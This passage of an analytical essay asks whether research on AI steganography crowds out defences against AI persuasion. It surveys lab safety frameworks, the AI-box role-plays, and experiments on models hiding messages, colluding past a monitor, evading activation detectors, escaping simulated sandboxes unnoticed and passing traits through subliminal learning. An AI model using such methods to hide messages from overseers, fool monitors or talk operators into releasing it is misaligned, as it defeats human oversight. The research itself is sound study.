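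Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the prohibition without removing subliminal ones, which took only a few more words. The narrower draft never became law, so nobody lost legal protection because of it. Scholars and legislators did spend time correcting it, and nobody has estimated how much else they would have done with that time. A ban on open, honest argument would also cover a great deal of ordinary advertising and politics, which explains its absence from the law more simply than a shortage of drafting time does.

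### Persuasion in the laboratories' safety frameworks

Company policy is a better test, because the people who write it do have to choose what to leave out. The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that name the dangers they will test their models for and the safeguards they will use. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It graded each on a scale from "low" to "critical".

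OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion when it revised its framework in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a capability. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet the conditions, but did not go through them one by one. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules against political manipulation, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for laws on labelling AI-generated content.

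Persuasion by people who use a model to run a campaign could fail to meet these conditions, since propagandists changed minds long before 2021 and a change in public opinion is usually gradual and sometimes reversible. But a hostile AI that talked its operators into releasing it would be doing something new, and the result might well be impossible to remedy. OpenAI's explanation does not discuss that case. The framework touches on it elsewhere, since its definition of long-range autonomy includes successful "social engineering", which means tricking people into giving access or information.

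The removal had critics and defenders. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter instead of a core risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post that criticized other parts of the revision, endorsed the removal in a footnote.

In the same revision that dropped persuasion, OpenAI added a category called Undermining Safeguards, which covers deception, sabotage and collusion between a model and the AI models that oversee it. OpenAI never said that this category replaced persuasion, and the structure of the framework makes that unlikely, even though the timing roughly fits the crowding-out argument. Undermining Safeguards is one of five "research categories", a list for dangers that do not meet the conditions for tracking but deserve more study. OpenAI moved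 nuclear and radiological threats from the tracked risks to this list, and it could have added persuasion as a sixth category.

The framework contains good evidence that companies ration attention, which supports the claim in the fourth premise that attention is limited. OpenAI explained in a footnote that it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". But the risks that got the attention were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. If anything displaced persuasion at OpenAI, it was probably those risks.

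Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) went in the opposite direction and announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could do severe harm without precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, keeps it. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially. The company has also begun to measure the ability. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described studies that randomly assigned people to a baseline without AI or to one of two AI conditions and recorded their attitudes before and after.

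The same framework has a separate level for stealth, a model's ability to get around basic oversight. This is a "tracked" level, a category Google DeepMind introduced in this version for significant risks that may appear at lower capability. Before the company releases a model that reaches the manipulation level, it must make a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The stealth level requires only periodic risk assessments. Google DeepMind's written rules are therefore stricter for persuasion, the reverse of what one would expect if work on hidden messages were crowding out work on persuasion.

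Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, last updated in February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research, but none for persuasion. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to satisfy a California law and other regulations, does cover harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written for the Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing before it.

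| Document | Readable persuasion | Deception or evasion by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Tracked | No category of its own |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Removed | Research category |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Listed, without tiers | Part of loss of control, with three tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2026 | Critical level, exploratory | Tracked level |
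| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | No threshold | Threshold for misaligned AI |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, 2025 | Covered | Covered as sabotage and loss of control |

OpenAI and Anthropic each address persuasion in the policy they wrote for regulators but not in their voluntary one. The most likely reason is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which includes harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. Outsiders now also use the code to assess developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares it with the main developers' risk lists, and names a published framework for five of the eight companies it covers. Legal drafting seems to have put persuasion back on the agenda, but OpenAI's policy for regulators mentions it without assigning tiers, which commits the company to very little.

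OpenAI's treatment of deception is more developed, but by less than the table might suggest, because OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory too. The second tier includes a model that can hide flaws in software from expert reviewers, which is the "poison pill" that worried Armstrong. No category in the right-hand column is specifically about messages hidden in answers, so even a company that had moved staff from persuasion to these subjects would mostly have moved them to sabotage and evasion.

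These policies may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the decision to the breach and to the hacking ability of a new model, Astra, neither of which involves persuasion. On 1 September OpenAI was still applying the old framework, and its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 revision.

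Constantin also reports one of the few public figures for the resources a safeguard needs. OpenAI now requires monitoring that samples every token during its most capable training runs, which adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. It had not been monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what that model could do. Monitoring on this scale could take resources from other safety work. But OpenAI added it in response to a break-in, not a theory about hidden messages, and a serious case of AI manipulation might similarly prompt spending on defences against persuasion.

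### How neglected the protection of readers is

The crowding-out argument also depends on defences against persuasion getting too little effort, and there is some testimony that they do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) write that "little work has developed or tested solutions to protect users" from being influenced by conversational AI. They then report that a short warning roughly halved the effect of political persuasion by a chatbot.

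Orchinik and Rand's remark deserves some weight, because Rand has co-written several of the main studies of AI persuasion and would probably know of rival work on defences. But it comes from an introduction, where researchers normally explain why their study was needed, and they didn't survey the field to support it. It also covers only conversational AI. Psychologists have studied how warnings affect persuasion by people since at least the 1970s, and Orchinik and Rand based their own warning on that research.

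If Orchinik and Rand are right that hardly anyone has tested warnings and lessons for readers against chatbots, the gap matters for Google DeepMind's policy in particular. The company argues against expensive security for highly manipulative models partly because it considers "social defenses" viable. It does not specify which defences it means, but warnings and lessons are obvious candidates.

Orchinik and Rand do not mention steganography or say why there has been so little work. One likely reason is that the subject is new. All the studies of AI persuasion they cite date from 2024 or later, so researchers have had only a couple of years to develop a response.

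### Why neglect is not displacement

Someone who works on concealed messages can reply that the two kinds of work draw on different researchers and funders. Orchinik is in a department of social and decision sciences, and Rand teaches information science and marketing. Their funding came from a programme on civic discourse at the Laude Institute. A cryptographer who stopped working on encrypted boxes would not be an obvious choice to run a survey experiment on housing policy, and a funder interested in civic discourse would not otherwise have paid for homomorphic encryption.

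This reply is convincing for universities but less so for companies. At OpenAI a single Safety Advisory Group oversees the whole Preparedness Framework, so the more time it spends on collusion between models, the less it has for persuasion. Armstrong wrote about both limited answers and manipulation, so the division is not complete among researchers either. A fair version of the fourth premise would be that the two subjects compete inside a few organisations and hardly at all outside them.

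A further reply is that the crowding-out argument assumes a human reader. AI models now read a lot of what other models write, either to check it or to act on it. Suppose the cook passes the answer about salt to a shopping assistant, which is also an AI. The cook sees sensible advice about lemon juice, while the assistant might pick up a hidden instruction to order something else. A model reviewing another model's answers might receive a hidden request to approve them, which would be one form of the collusion that OpenAI lists. Nobody has been persuaded in either case, and a warning to the cook would not help. Whether current models can do this is a separate question, but if they can, it is irrelevant that people cannot decode the messages.

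Human review, one of the measures that the crowding-out argument favours, increasingly involves AI models that filter or summarise text before a person sees it. If a hidden message could subvert those models, the people relying on them would also be easier to persuade. Some work on hidden messages therefore also helps protect readers, and cutting it could leave them worse off.

A defence can be neglected without another defence having displaced it. Reader training may receive little effort because the threat is new, because OpenAI regards such training as a job for society at large, or because no company has yet had the kind of incident that makes it spend a fifth more on computing. None of these explanations involves steganography. To tell whether they or crowding out explain the neglect, we would need to know where the effort would have gone without the work on hidden messages. The history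 of Article 5, the company frameworks and Orchinik and Rand's paper don't measure that. The claim that work on hidden messages has crowded out work on persuasion is therefore an argument rather than a finding, and the documents give it little support.

A more modest claim, that new money should go to work on open persuasion, could hold even if work on hidden messages has taken no money from that field. A funder who can pay for one more project has to compare what it would achieve in each field. If readable argument moves people a great deal and concealed messages seldom reach a capable decoder, the money should go to protecting readers from open persuasion. The choice then depends on how strong each threat is and how well the defences work.

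## The dispute over whether any text could overpower a careful reader

Limits on answers, human review and reader training are worthwhile only if they make a difference to the reader. Some people who have thought about confined AI doubt that they would, for opposite reasons. Some argue that a capable enough AI could write something that defeats any reader, however well prepared, so the only safe course is not to build such a system, or at least never to read what it writes. Others argue that a printed page, read slowly, cannot reliably take over anyone's mind, so elaborate protection is unnecessary. Both views appear in the 2010 comments on Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*.

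### Nesov's case for not building it

Vladimir Nesov thought an AI might manipulate its operator without sending any message. It could create "extraordinary people in its mind", and an operator who suspected this would hesitate to switch off the machine because that would kill them. Another commenter imagined a crueller version in which the operator expects the AI to torture such people until somebody releases it, and asked why running the program in a box was any better than not running it.

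Someone proposed using guards without a conscience. Nesov replied that this addressed only one example of a broader problem, because guards who don't care about imaginary victims still care about something else. The AI might offer them extraordinarily tasty recipes, get-rich-quick schemes that actually work, or magically beautiful music. Nesov concluded that "the winning move is not to play", since the defender was "bound to miss something".

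Recipes and music would work only if they reached the guards, and Christiano's box was meant to release only what an automatic check had approved. Only the imagined prisoners would work without any output from the box, and Christiano answered that this danger exists before anyone builds a box, so the box doesn't add to it. Nesov's general point, that an attacker needs only one weakness the defender has overlooked, is harder to dismiss. But it applies to every defence against a cleverer opponent, and one commenter asked why it should count against confining an AI and not against trying to build a friendly one.

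Christiano's view was closer to Nesov's than this exchange suggests. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* he advised being "really, really scared of letting it say anything at all", and said he did not think boxing was a good idea. He studied boxing partly because nobody has much control over when a dangerous AI becomes possible, and refusing to take part only helps if everyone else refuses too.

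Armstrong and O'Rourke mention feigned benevolence, along with bribes, threats and tricks, as a way for an oracle to win over its controllers. A determined reader can turn down a bribe, but feigned benevolence is probably more dangerous because a conscientious reader would have good reasons to release a truly benevolent AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that weak manipulative oracles already exist, such as news programs that feed people stories confirming what they think.

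Armstrong and O'Rourke only assume that a message capable of freeing the AI exists, and none of this shows that one does. They also propose an AI restricted to a list of harmless answers, and another with no motive to influence its readers, rather than concluding that every output is unsafe to read.

### The AI-box role-plays

Yudkowsky tried to settle the dispute by playing the AI himself. In March 2002 he spent at least two hours in a private chat with Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper and would receive $10 if he kept the AI in its box. Russell let it out, and so did David McFadzean in July, playing for $20. Both men had doubted beforehand that even a superhuman AI could persuade them to.

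The only rules agreed for these two games were secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set for future players:

- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or for none, but has to keep talking until the time is up, and may not consult friends.
- The player acting as the AI may not offer real money or make real threats.
- That player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one, and the gatekeeper cannot report that it killed the patients.
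- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it.

The last rule excludes escape through a flawed or malicious design. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a player describes designing nanobots that the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers checked and approved. In reality this would have amounted to an escape, but it did not count under the rules. The player also hopes that safety researchers aren't spending too much on defences against persuasion just because the subject is intellectually stimulating, which is nearly the opposite of the crowding-out argument.

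Yudkowsky later played three more games, after people began offering thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won one, lost two and stopped. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he explained that he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Yudkowsky therefore won three of his five games, which is remarkable for someone who could only type. Both losses came when the gatekeeper had a lot of money at stake. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game later wrote of having tried to be indifferent to the money, and expected Yudkowsky to lose to anyone with a real reason to win. That gatekeeper still supports boxing. Others on the forum replied that a large bet makes the game less realistic, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when releasing the AI would be right within the story. A real gatekeeper would have much more to fear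 and to hope for than a player does, so it isn't obvious whether games with large or small bets are the better guide.

Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reported one victory as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. To find out whether the win as the AI was skill or luck, Tuxedage then played the AI against the two highest bidders and lost both times. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Some gatekeepers have described their defeats, as in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the success rate of people playing the AI surprisingly high, but nobody knows what that rate is because there is no register of all games.

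Yudkowsky's rules forbid either player to reveal what happened unless both agree. He did not want sceptics to read the winning argument and say it would never have worked on them. This worry is reasonable, but the secrecy means that outsiders cannot tell what changed the gatekeepers' minds. It might have been an argument that would work on a real guard, or one that worked only because the AI player controlled the facts of the story. Some forum members suspected that the gatekeepers gave in so that the public would take AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky said there was no special trick and that he won "the hard way". He also played expensive games that he then lost, which counts against collusion.

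The games show that a person's confidence that they can't be persuaded is a poor guide to whether they can be. Yudkowsky argued that someone who can't think of a convincing argument has only failed to find one so far. But this doesn't show that a convincing argument exists for every reader, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### What a slowly read page could do

A commenter on the opposing side thought a mind-destroying book was an attractive idea for science fiction, but that text and diagrams on a page, "read slowly in the usual way", lacked the bandwidth to "rapidly and reliably" hack any human. The commenter still advised caution and accepted that a few volunteers might get hurt.

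Bandwidth is the weaker part of this argument, because a message's effect depends on what the audience already believes and wants. "The building is on fire" is very short but can empty a theatre. The slow reading is a better reason for confidence, because a reader can put a book down, look things up, or ask a friend. A book also stays the same when an argument is failing, whereas Yudkowsky could notice this in a chat and try another argument. The role-plays are therefore better evidence about conversation than about a fixed text.

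Someone replied that people have already written such books and "call them bibles". On this view, an appealing idea is enough to capture an imperfect reasoner. Scriptures and political ideologies have changed how enormous numbers of people live, and some people have died for them. But they have seldom changed people quickly, and families, congregations and parties usually did much of the persuading. Many people also read the scriptures of another faith without converting. The comparison is strong evidence that text can help to change some people's lives drastically, but poor evidence that a book could win over anyone who read it.

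### The textbook that researchers rewrite

The same discussion produced a proposal for getting useful ideas out of a hostile AI without exposing everyone to its words. The AI would write the textbook that Christiano had called absurd to read, on how to build a friendly AI. One group of researchers would study it and write a new textbook for a second group, who would never see the original. The second group would do the same for a third, and so on, until the last group built the friendly AI. The repeated rewriting was meant to break "any brittle manipulation patterns".

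If a text's harm depends on an exact phrase, a particular order of examples or a message hidden in the choice of synonyms, it is unlikely to survive when somebody explains the text's theory in their own words. If such a pattern has an even chance of surviving each rewriting, its chance of surviving five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

Christiano objected that a textbook able to hijack its reader could also make that reader write a similarly destructive book for the next reader. The manipulation would then no longer be easily lost in rewriting, because the rewriters would be trying to preserve it. If it survived each rewriting 99% of the time, it would have a 95% chance of surviving all five.

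The sceptic about mind-destroying books answered that captured readers "would only be ordinarily intelligent". Someone who has fallen for a brilliant argument can't necessarily write another one as good. The project could also detect and quarantine the victims, and perhaps treat them. This is a fair reply if capturing each reader requires superhuman writing, but it is less convincing if captured readers can copy the passages that persuaded them, or if the idea is persuasive in anybody's words. Religions, for example, have survived translation into hundreds of languages. Detecting the victims could also be difficult, since a researcher who has quietly adopted a bad idea may look just like one who has learned something.

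The textbook could also do harm without overpowering any reader. If its theory contains a hidden mistake that leads to an unfriendly AI, honest researchers who believe the theory will pass the mistake on, and may explain it more clearly each time. The sceptic conceded that nobody could trust the book's methods even if reading it was harmless. When the person who had brought up bibles asked how confident anyone could be of spotting "the best hand-waving ever written", the answer was "Not confident at all." Rewriting a text could plausibly protect readers from tricks of wording, but it would do little to protect them from false ideas.

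### Some readers, a chosen reader and any reader

People in this debate often move between three claims: that an AI's text could change the minds of some readers, that it could change the mind of a particular person chosen in advance, and that it could make anyone do whatever the AI wanted. Evidence for one of them can be almost worthless for another. Suppose that a text has a 10% chance of persuading each reader, independently of the others. If 50 people read it, the chance that it persuades at least one is

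1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

A text that persuades one reader in ten would fail nine times out of ten against a gatekeeper picked beforehand. An AI whose answers reach the public may need to persuade only some readers, but an AI with a single gatekeeper has to persuade that person.

Experiments that randomly assign some people to read a persuasive text can show whether it changes some readers' views. They usually report the average change, which doesn't show how far any one person moved. On a 100-point scale, an average shift of three points among a thousand readers could mean that everyone moved three points, or that 30 people moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move.

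Researchers testing the claim about a chosen reader would have to name the person and the desired action before the attempt, and report every failure. The AI-box games come closest to such a test. Hal Finney, a reader of the original rules, suggested that other people first question the gatekeeper in public, so that everyone could see how firm the refusal was. Tuxedage, after winning, thought that no easy trigger works on everybody, but that there might be a difficult one for each opponent. If that is right, an AI with detailed information about its reader is more dangerous than one without it.

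The claim about any reader is much harder to support. Even five straight wins would be weak evidence, because a player who succeeds only 55% of the time has about a 5% chance of winning five in a row. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of readers would resist, a researcher would need about 300 straight successes with readers picked at random. A single refusal disproves the claim for a particular writer, so Yudkowsky's losses disprove it for him, but they can't show what a superhuman AI could do. The most useful evidence would probably come from testing successive AI models on forewarned readers who have a strong reason to refuse, to see whether the success rate keeps climbing towards 100% or levels off.

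Someone could reject boxing without believing that an AI can control everyone. In a later discussion of the role-plays, one participant argued that if an AI has even a 1% chance of talking its way out, no other lock can make the box more than 99% secure. When the possible loss is human extinction, 1% may be too much. Defences against persuasion would be pointless only if the AI were certain to win despite them. A rule or a warning that cut the chance from 1% to 0.1% would remove nine-tenths of the danger, so the participant's argument makes such defences more valuable.

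There are also many options between reading everything an AI writes and reading nothing. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* contrasts letting an AI onto the internet with asking it multiplication questions that it may answer only with yes or no. Both let the AI influence the world, but the second gives it much less influence. The post also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a sufficiently powerful system could gain overwhelming capabilities "given any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", though this does not cover a channel so narrow that it carries only a yes or a no.

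## Whether AI models can hide messages, and who could read them

A hidden message can do harm only if the AI can write it and a decoder can extract it. Unlike persuasion, it doesn't work through what readers take in. In 2010 Christiano and his commenters had to guess at both abilities, but researchers have since measured them.

### Why no test might find the message

Suppose an honest model, asked about table salt, recommends lemon juice first in three answers out of four and vinegar first in the rest. A careless sender uses lemon juice for 0 and vinegar for 1. An encrypted message contains about as many 1s as 0s, so vinegar now comes first about half the time. No single answer looks odd, but an inspector who collects a hundred answers will find about 50 that recommend vinegar first, where about 25 would be normal.

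Relative entropy measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that an honest writer produces the text *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the secret sender does, the relative entropy is

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

For the careless sender this comes to

0.75 log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19 bits

This is the average amount of evidence of honesty that an honest answer gives the inspector. The evidence adds up over many answers, so a hundred of them expose the sender.

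The relative entropy is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined perfectly secure steganography as having zero relative entropy. The inspector sees only the text, and each text is then equally likely with or without a hidden message, so a test that flags 5% of the sender's answers will also flag 5% of honest ones. Wang and Moulin conclude in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message.

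People can't meet this condition, because nobody has an exact description of how a person chooses words. Cachin told Quanta Magazine, in *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, that it was "not feasible" for human writing. A language model, however, calculates a probability for every possible next word, and a program then picks one at random. Christian Schroeder de Witt, Samuel Sokota and others showed in 2023 that an encrypted message can replace those random picks without changing any of the probabilities, which makes it possible to hide a message perfectly in an AI's answers.

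The sender and the decoder have to share a secret key, and *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) specifies that they exchange it over a secure channel beforehand. Both also need to know the probabilities of the ordinary text, which the inspector may know too.

Until recently, such schemes were fragile because the sender and decoder had to compute matching probabilities. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) tested two well-known schemes in which the decoder repeats the sender's calculation. The decoder recovered every message when it used the same type of chip as the sender, but none when it used a different type, even though the probabilities differed by only about 1%. Fleshman's own scheme tolerates such differences, so defenders can no longer count on mismatched equipment to garble a message. In the tests, it recovered every message even when the decoder ran a different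 model, and programs trained to spot hidden text could not tell its output from ordinary answers.

These methods can also hide long messages. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, hid an attack on Julius Caesar inside a recipe for roast boar, using a small model that runs on a laptop. At that rate, RationalSieve's page of nanobot instructions would fit into one page-long answer instead of 75. Another language model can usually tell the original from the fake by picking the text to which it assigns the higher probability. But *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports a relative entropy of zero, meaning that text with a hidden message has the same probability distribution as the model's ordinary text, while using nearly all the capacity that the model's random choices offer.

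In all this work, the sender is a person whose software controls how the model's words are picked. A confined AI has no such control, because the developer's program makes the random picks. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) similarly observes that these methods don't make concealment a property of the model itself. The theorem shows that inspecting answers can't rule out a hidden message, but experiments are needed to find out whether a confined AI could write one.

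### What models can do without such software

Small models can hide short messages when given explicit instructions, but they do so unreliably. For *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to answer ordinary questions while hiding a private message according to a rule, and collected 7,200 answers. Under one rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered the message from 331 of 400 of its own answers. The answers could hold little hidden text, and in one example a single letter took eight words to hide. GPT-5.4 mini followed the simplest rule completely in 210 of 400 answers. That number fell to 17 under a slightly harder version of the rule, mostly because the model's answers were too short to hold the message.

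The decoder was also less exact than its score suggests. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 answers, Gemini still returned the original message 44 times and the altered one four times, probably because it filled in the most likely word. But when they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases.

A harder test is whether two models can work out a code that nobody gave them. A confined AI has had no chance to agree on a code with an accomplice, which seemed to favour the warden in the comparison with the prisoners' problem. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated security incident. One model knew which of four network connections was malicious and had orders to keep this confidential. It wrote a summary of an unrelated public report, and a monitor blocked any summary that appeared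 to disclose or encode the finding. A second model read the summary and chose a connection to block, and both models then learned whether the choice was right. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

After 60 rounds, the results depended heavily on which model wrote the summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol was the reader throughout, and a summary that the monitor rejected counted as a failure.

| Model writing the summaries | Correct choices at the end | Summaries the monitor approved |
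|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Each summary carried up to two bits, since log₂ 4 = 2. When the researchers swapped in a summary written for a different connection, the reader chose that connection in all 160 cases, so the wording clearly carried the information. This is the best evidence so far that a model can conceal a message without anyone supplying a method. But the experiment rewarded the pair for leaking the finding and gave them dozens of rounds of feedback. An AI in a box would get such feedback only if the person asking the questions somehow relayed whether a distant decoder had understood.

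People can also train a model to hide messages. In one scenario, an attacker alters an open model and publishes it, a bank installs it on an isolated computer, and the attacker searches the bank's public documents for secrets the model has hidden in them. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) recovered the exact secret from 30%, 43% and 19% of the outputs of three such models. The later models in *Now You (Still) See Me* reached 58–79% with 32-bit secrets, which a blind guess would get right about once in 81 million tries.

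### What monitors can no longer see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, is about monitors that read an AI agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties these monitors rely on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

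*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model had managed six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this without being told to.

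AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try. It refused in 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

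None of these tests involved a message hidden in an answer. A model that solves a problem silently conceals its working but communicates nothing. The results still matter because composing a hidden message takes planning, and monitors are more likely to catch a plan that the model writes down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The evaluator METR has so far found no evidence that OpenAI's agents successfully tampered with their written reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技.

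### Who the decoder would be

A person who reads an answer in the usual way gets only the advice about lemon juice. The closest measurements come from models that lacked some of what they needed to decode the message. When Dineen and colleagues gave Sol's summaries to a reader with no memory of the earlier rounds, it chose correctly 26.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. The first premise of the crowding-out argument, that a message can't persuade someone who can't decode it, seems sound.

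A model may fail to read a hidden message even when it knows the message is there. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 answers and the rule for hiding the messages. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Most of the difficulty was in knowing where to look. On another set of 72 answers, an explanation of how to find the hidden symbols raised Haiku's score from 5 to 57. So a poor decoder can become a fairly good one, but someone has to give it that explanation.

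The attacker who trained the bank's model doesn't have this problem, because they built the code into it. An AI with plans of its own would need a partner, and the obvious candidate is a copy of itself. Dineen and colleagues asked fresh copies of Sol, each on its own, to match four sentences about the weather with four secret values. The copies acting as writers and those acting as readers favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When the writer kept to that order, a new reader got every value right without practice.

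But the developer can also break any code that a copy can read without preparation. Artem Karpov, who has surveyed this research on LessWrong, points out that if the decoder has no secret key or hidden knowledge, a monitor can run the same model on the text and recover the message. An AI therefore has to choose between a code that any copy of it could read, including the developer's, and a code that depends on private history, which requires repeated contact with the decoder. RationalSieve's scenario, in which a stranger anywhere on Earth extracts a weapon design from a published answer, needs a decoder with neither the history nor the key, and none of these experiments produced such a decoder.

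### Looking for the message inside the model

The activity inside a model might reveal a hidden message even if the words of its answer can't. Anwar and colleagues give another reason to examine that activity. Older detection methods compare suspicious text with text known to be innocent, but no such text is available for a model's reasoning, because a developer who distrusts a model has no version of it known to be honest.

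The detectors in *Now You (Still) See Me* try to reconstruct a secret from the numbers that a model computes as it writes. The researchers trained five models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters each, to leak secrets from their prompts. They then built a simple detector and a more flexible one, each set to raise a false alarm on 5% of unmodified models. Each detector caught four of the five leaking models, and together they caught all five. If a bank rejected every model that set off either detector, it could wrongly reject up to 10% of harmless models. If one model in a thousand were leaking secrets, the bank could turn away about a hundred harmless models for each harmful one it caught.

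The researchers then trained the five models to evade the simple detector. Afterwards neither detector caught any of them, even though the models had never been trained against the flexible one, and all five still leaked their secrets. The training lowered their performance on standard tests by 1–8%.

Both detectors caught all five models again when the researchers used prompts that fixed the form of a sentence and varied only its topic. Their explanation is that an evasive model mixes the secret with the many harmless ways of phrasing the same thing, so removing those options exposes it. Armstrong had a similar reason for limiting an oracle's answers, though he wanted to prevent the message and this method only exposes it. An attacker who expected such prompts could presumably train a model to evade detection on them too.

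The method also requires the tester to plant known secrets and check whether the detector can reconstruct them. This suits a bank worried about its account numbers, but it is less clear what a developer should plant when an AI might be hiding a message of its own. Missed detections can also weaken other defences. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) found that rewriting every answer gave much more protection than rewriting only those a detector had flagged.

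### Models that learn from the text

Training on text may also change a model without the model decoding anything. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misbehaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666.

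The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins. Training a copy on a model's output makes the copy more like that model in general, including in ways that have nothing to do with numbers. The lists contain no code for "owl" that a person or another program could extract, and showing them to a model in a prompt did not pass on the preference. Subliminal learning is therefore a poor example of a hidden message, but it is a real danger when confining an AI. If a developer trains the next version on the answers of an AI it doesn't trust, the new version may inherit whatever was wrong with the old one, even if the old AI had no accomplice and didn't intend it. A successor built from a different starting model would be much safer.

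A hostile AI might also try this on purpose, with text that anyone can read. For example, it could write short stories in which characters cheat and come out ahead, which a developer then uses to train a new model. Each story could look harmless by itself, but the new model might still learn to cheat. A human reviewer could at least notice the cheating in the stories, whereas a list of numbers would contain no visible sign of it.

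### Slanted wording that anyone can read

Several experiments that researchers have described as steganography involve no hidden writing. Karpov gives the example of a model that assessed loan applications and learned, under pressure from a monitor, to describe the English applicant in a more negative or questioning way. The researchers wrote that it had learned to "steganographically encode" its reasoning. Karpov calls this dog-whistling because every word is legible and only its significance depends on the reader. Steganography, by contrast, always involves something an ordinary reader cannot make out.

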